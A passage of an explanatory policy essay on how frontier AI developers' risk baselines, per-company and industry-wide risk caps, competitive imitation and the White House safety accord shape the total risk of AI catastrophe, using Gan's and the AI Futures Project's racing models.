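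The result also depends on the baseline. A company can compare its new model with a competitor's latest one, with its own previous one, or with the models available at some fixed date. Suppose two companies each start with a 1% risk, and each may release a model up to one percentage point riskier than the other's latest. If they take turns, their risks reach 10% and 11% after ten releases in total, and the combined risk rises from 2% to about 20%. If both had used the original 1% as their baseline, neither could have gone above 2%, and the combined risk would have stayed below 4%.

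Williams and colleagues call this gradual accumulation a "boiling frog" dynamic. A fixed baseline prevents it, and Anthropic uses one for part of its policy. To judge whether a model could help a team develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic suggests comparing what the team could do with the model to what it could do in a world with only the best AI of 2023.

Anthropic also requires itself to disclose when it relies on marginal risk. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish how it compares with competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If its small contribution is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report. These rules do not limit how much risk Anthropic may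 add.

### Limits for each company and for the whole industry

A government could instead limit the risk itself. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the source of the 1% monthly cap mentioned earlier, proposes that outside assessors with the same access as employees estimate each company's risk in advance. The government would then use a weighted average of their estimates.

The 1% comes from a judgment about the whole industry. The group thinks regulation could reduce the 75% risk in its full-speed, 18-month example to about 40% without letting China overtake the United States. Spreading a 40% risk over 18 months and three companies gives an average of roughly 1% per company per month. The monthly maximum would be higher than this average because the early months would probably be less dangerous than the later ones.

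If the number of companies changes, a cap of 1% no longer gives a total of 40%. The table assumes that every company stays exactly at the cap for 18 months and that failures are independent. The last column gives the monthly cap that would keep the total at 40%:

| Number of companies | Total risk at 1% a month | Each company's hazard share | Monthly cap for a 40% total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 100% | 2.8% |
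| 3 | 42% | 33% | 0.94% |
| 5 | 60% | 20% | 0.57% |
| 10 | 84% | 10% | 0.28% |

With ten companies, a catastrophe is very likely even though every company obeys the rule. No company stands out, so a regulator who looked only for the worst offender would find nothing to correct. A company could also double the risk it is allowed by splitting in two. If all the companies' failures had a single common cause, the total risk would stay at 17% regardless of the number of companies, but a regulator could not safely assume a common cause.

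A limit on the industry's total risk avoids this problem, but someone has to divide it among the companies. Suppose a government limits the total to 10% and divides the hazard equally among five developers, allowing each a risk of about 2.1%. In the outlier industry, only A would have to cut its risk, and the total would fall to 5.9% because the other four would not use their full allowances. In the even industry, all five would have to cut their risks by more than half.

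Companies could also trade their allowances, as factories trade permits to pollute. In the outlier industry, A could then buy the others' unused allowances and keep a risk of 6.3%. When the companies' risks add together, the total still stays within the 10% limit. For misuse, though, trading would be a mistake, because an attacker who looks for the weakest model would have a 6.3% chance of success instead of 2.1%.

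Any limit on total risk requires an assessor who considers all the companies together. Otherwise, a flaw that five companies share would count five times. The limit would also have to be divided again whenever a new company reached the frontier, and the existing companies would probably resist giving up part of their allowances.

Developers may be unable to meet a strict limit quickly enough. In the scenario from Gan's paper on risk ceilings, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous for a ceiling close to 1% a month if nobody did safety research. Reducing the hazard that far would take at least 17 months, even if a company devoted all its computing power to safety. Gan allows 30 months for all of development, made up of 18 months at full speed and a year's delay. The ceiling is therefore out of reach if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's central figure, and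 nobody has measured its productivity.

The one-year delay comes from the AI Futures Project, which estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. The group would base the American limit on what the United States could achieve alone, and says the government could relax it if China accelerated. This is a competitor-contingent clause for a whole country, and it has the same weakness as a company's, because developers that the government can't regulate would influence how much risk it accepts from the ones it can regulate.

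The group acknowledges that risk estimates are subjective and that a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked. It also proposes simpler rules, such as requiring every company to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. Auditors could check those shares more easily than risk estimates, but the rules would not guarantee any particular level of risk.

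### When careful developers copy careless ones

All these calculations hold the developers' risks fixed while one of them changes. Williams and colleagues warn that this may not happen, because one company that abandons a safety practice could lead many others to do the same. The table shows what would happen to the outlier industry if developers B to E became less careful while A stayed at 20%:

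| Risk of each other developer | Total risk | A's hazard share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23.2% | 85% |
| 5% | 34.8% | 52% |
| 10% | 47.5% | 35% |
| 20% | 67.2% | 20% |

A no longer accounts for most of the hazard once each of the other developers' risks passes about 5.4%. If they imitate A completely, the total risk nearly triples and A accounts for only a fifth of the hazard. In the even industry, complete imitation would raise each of the five developers' risks to 8% and the total from 25.1% to 34.1%.

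A developer's decision can affect total risk far more than its marginal risk suggests if other developers follow. If B alone moved to A's level, total risk in the outlier industry would rise by about 15 percentage points, to 37.9%. If C, D and E then followed, it would rise by another 29 points. A company that assumed its competitors would not react would miss about two-thirds of the increase.

Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one in 2023, which is evidence that companies copy the form of each other's policies. The weakened pledges to pause show that companies can also follow each other in loosening them.

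### One developer's restraint and a common rule

Whether a careful developer achieves much by slowing down on its own depends on how its competitors respond. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* includes a calculation of this for three identical developers, each choosing how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Spending less delays the final system but gives safety research more time, which lowers the hazard.

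Each developer has two reasons not to slow down. Money that arrives later is worth less, and a later arrival reduces its chance of winning the commercial prize. It also counts only the reduction in its own hazard, a third of what the industry would gain if all three slowed down. Gan shows that developers acting separately will accept another month's delay only if a month's delay by everyone would lower the industry's cumulative hazard by at least

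Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. With three developers, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If one rule binds all three, nobody gains or loses a place in the race, so the required reduction is only r, or 0.25%. Developers acting separately therefore demand 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay.

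When they race, they spend half of their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. The next table compares what happens if one developer cuts its research share with what happens if a rule makes all three cut theirs to the same level:

| Research share after the cut | Other two developers' response | Risk if one developer cuts | Risk if all three cut | Part of the common rule's benefit from one developer |
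|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | Cut from 50% to 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | Cut from 50% to 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | Cut from 50% to 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

A common rule is far better, but one developer's restraint still lowers the total risk by up to 18 percentage points. Most of that reduction comes from the drop in the developer's own hazard. If the other two developers did not respond, the total risk would fall to about 61%. Their partial slowdown accounts for the remaining four points. Gan notes that competitors might instead speed up if the prize were smaller relative to what they would earn anyway.

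This seems to contradict Anthropic's warning about one-sided pauses, but Gan's model leaves out the reasons for that warning. In the model, each developer's safety research protects only its own AI, so slowing down doesn't deprive the others of useful discoveries. The danger also comes from every developer, rather than only from the first to finish. Because the three developers are identical, the model can't show what happens when a careful developer loses ground to a reckless one.

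The result also depends on how Gan distributes the hazard. Each of N developers has 1/N of the industry's hazard, so at a given pace the total doesn't depend on the number of developers. Three racing developers then have a risk of about 37% each, which combine to give the 75% total. If each had a 75% risk instead, the total would be 98%. One developer slowing almost to a halt would lower that only to 94% if the others carried on as before, so restraint would seem nearly pointless.

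Dividing the hazard in this way also means that a new competitor doesn't add to the risk just by joining, as it normally would. Risk still rises with more developers in Gan's main version, from 53% with two to 81% with four or five, but only because they race harder. In another version, each developer's hazard does not depend on how many others there are. At the same pace, the risk would then be about 60% with two developers and 90% with five. Developers may slow down as more join, but Gan finds that the total risk still rises in every case from one developer to five.

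The common rule in the first row is extreme because its research share of 0.06% almost stops capability research, and development takes 69 months. If a rule could delay the final system by at most a year, it could lower the risk in Gan's scenario from 75% to 47% at best. If the risk at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the best common rule without a deadline would lower it to about 4%. These results come from one scenario with assumed inputs, so the gap between separate and joint restraint is more informative than any single percentage.

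### The White House accord

In Gan's model, developers would not keep a voluntary promise to stay at the common pace, because each would gain by breaking it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not include such a promise. According to Gan, it calls for four layers of protection at each company: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards.

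The accord carries no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, although the text says its steps might later become law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

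Gan expects the accord to lower risk without slowing the race. If the audits led every developer to raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk in the three-developer scenario would fall from 75% to 54%. The developers would also raise their spending on capability research from 50% to 75%, which would offset some of the benefit. With the same spending on safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%. Gan does not model how well the audits would work.

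The accord also covers only the companies that signed it. If the riskiest developer signed, better controls there could remove much of the total risk. Otherwise, the benefit could be as small as the 1.6-point reduction from halving every risk except A's in the outlier industry.

Audits could still make Anthropic's competitor-contingent commitments more useful. Anthropic will match its competitors' safeguards only when it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors are safe, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. Independent audits of its American competitors could provide some of that evidence, but the accord does not require companies to publish the results and provides no information about DeepSeek or Mistral.
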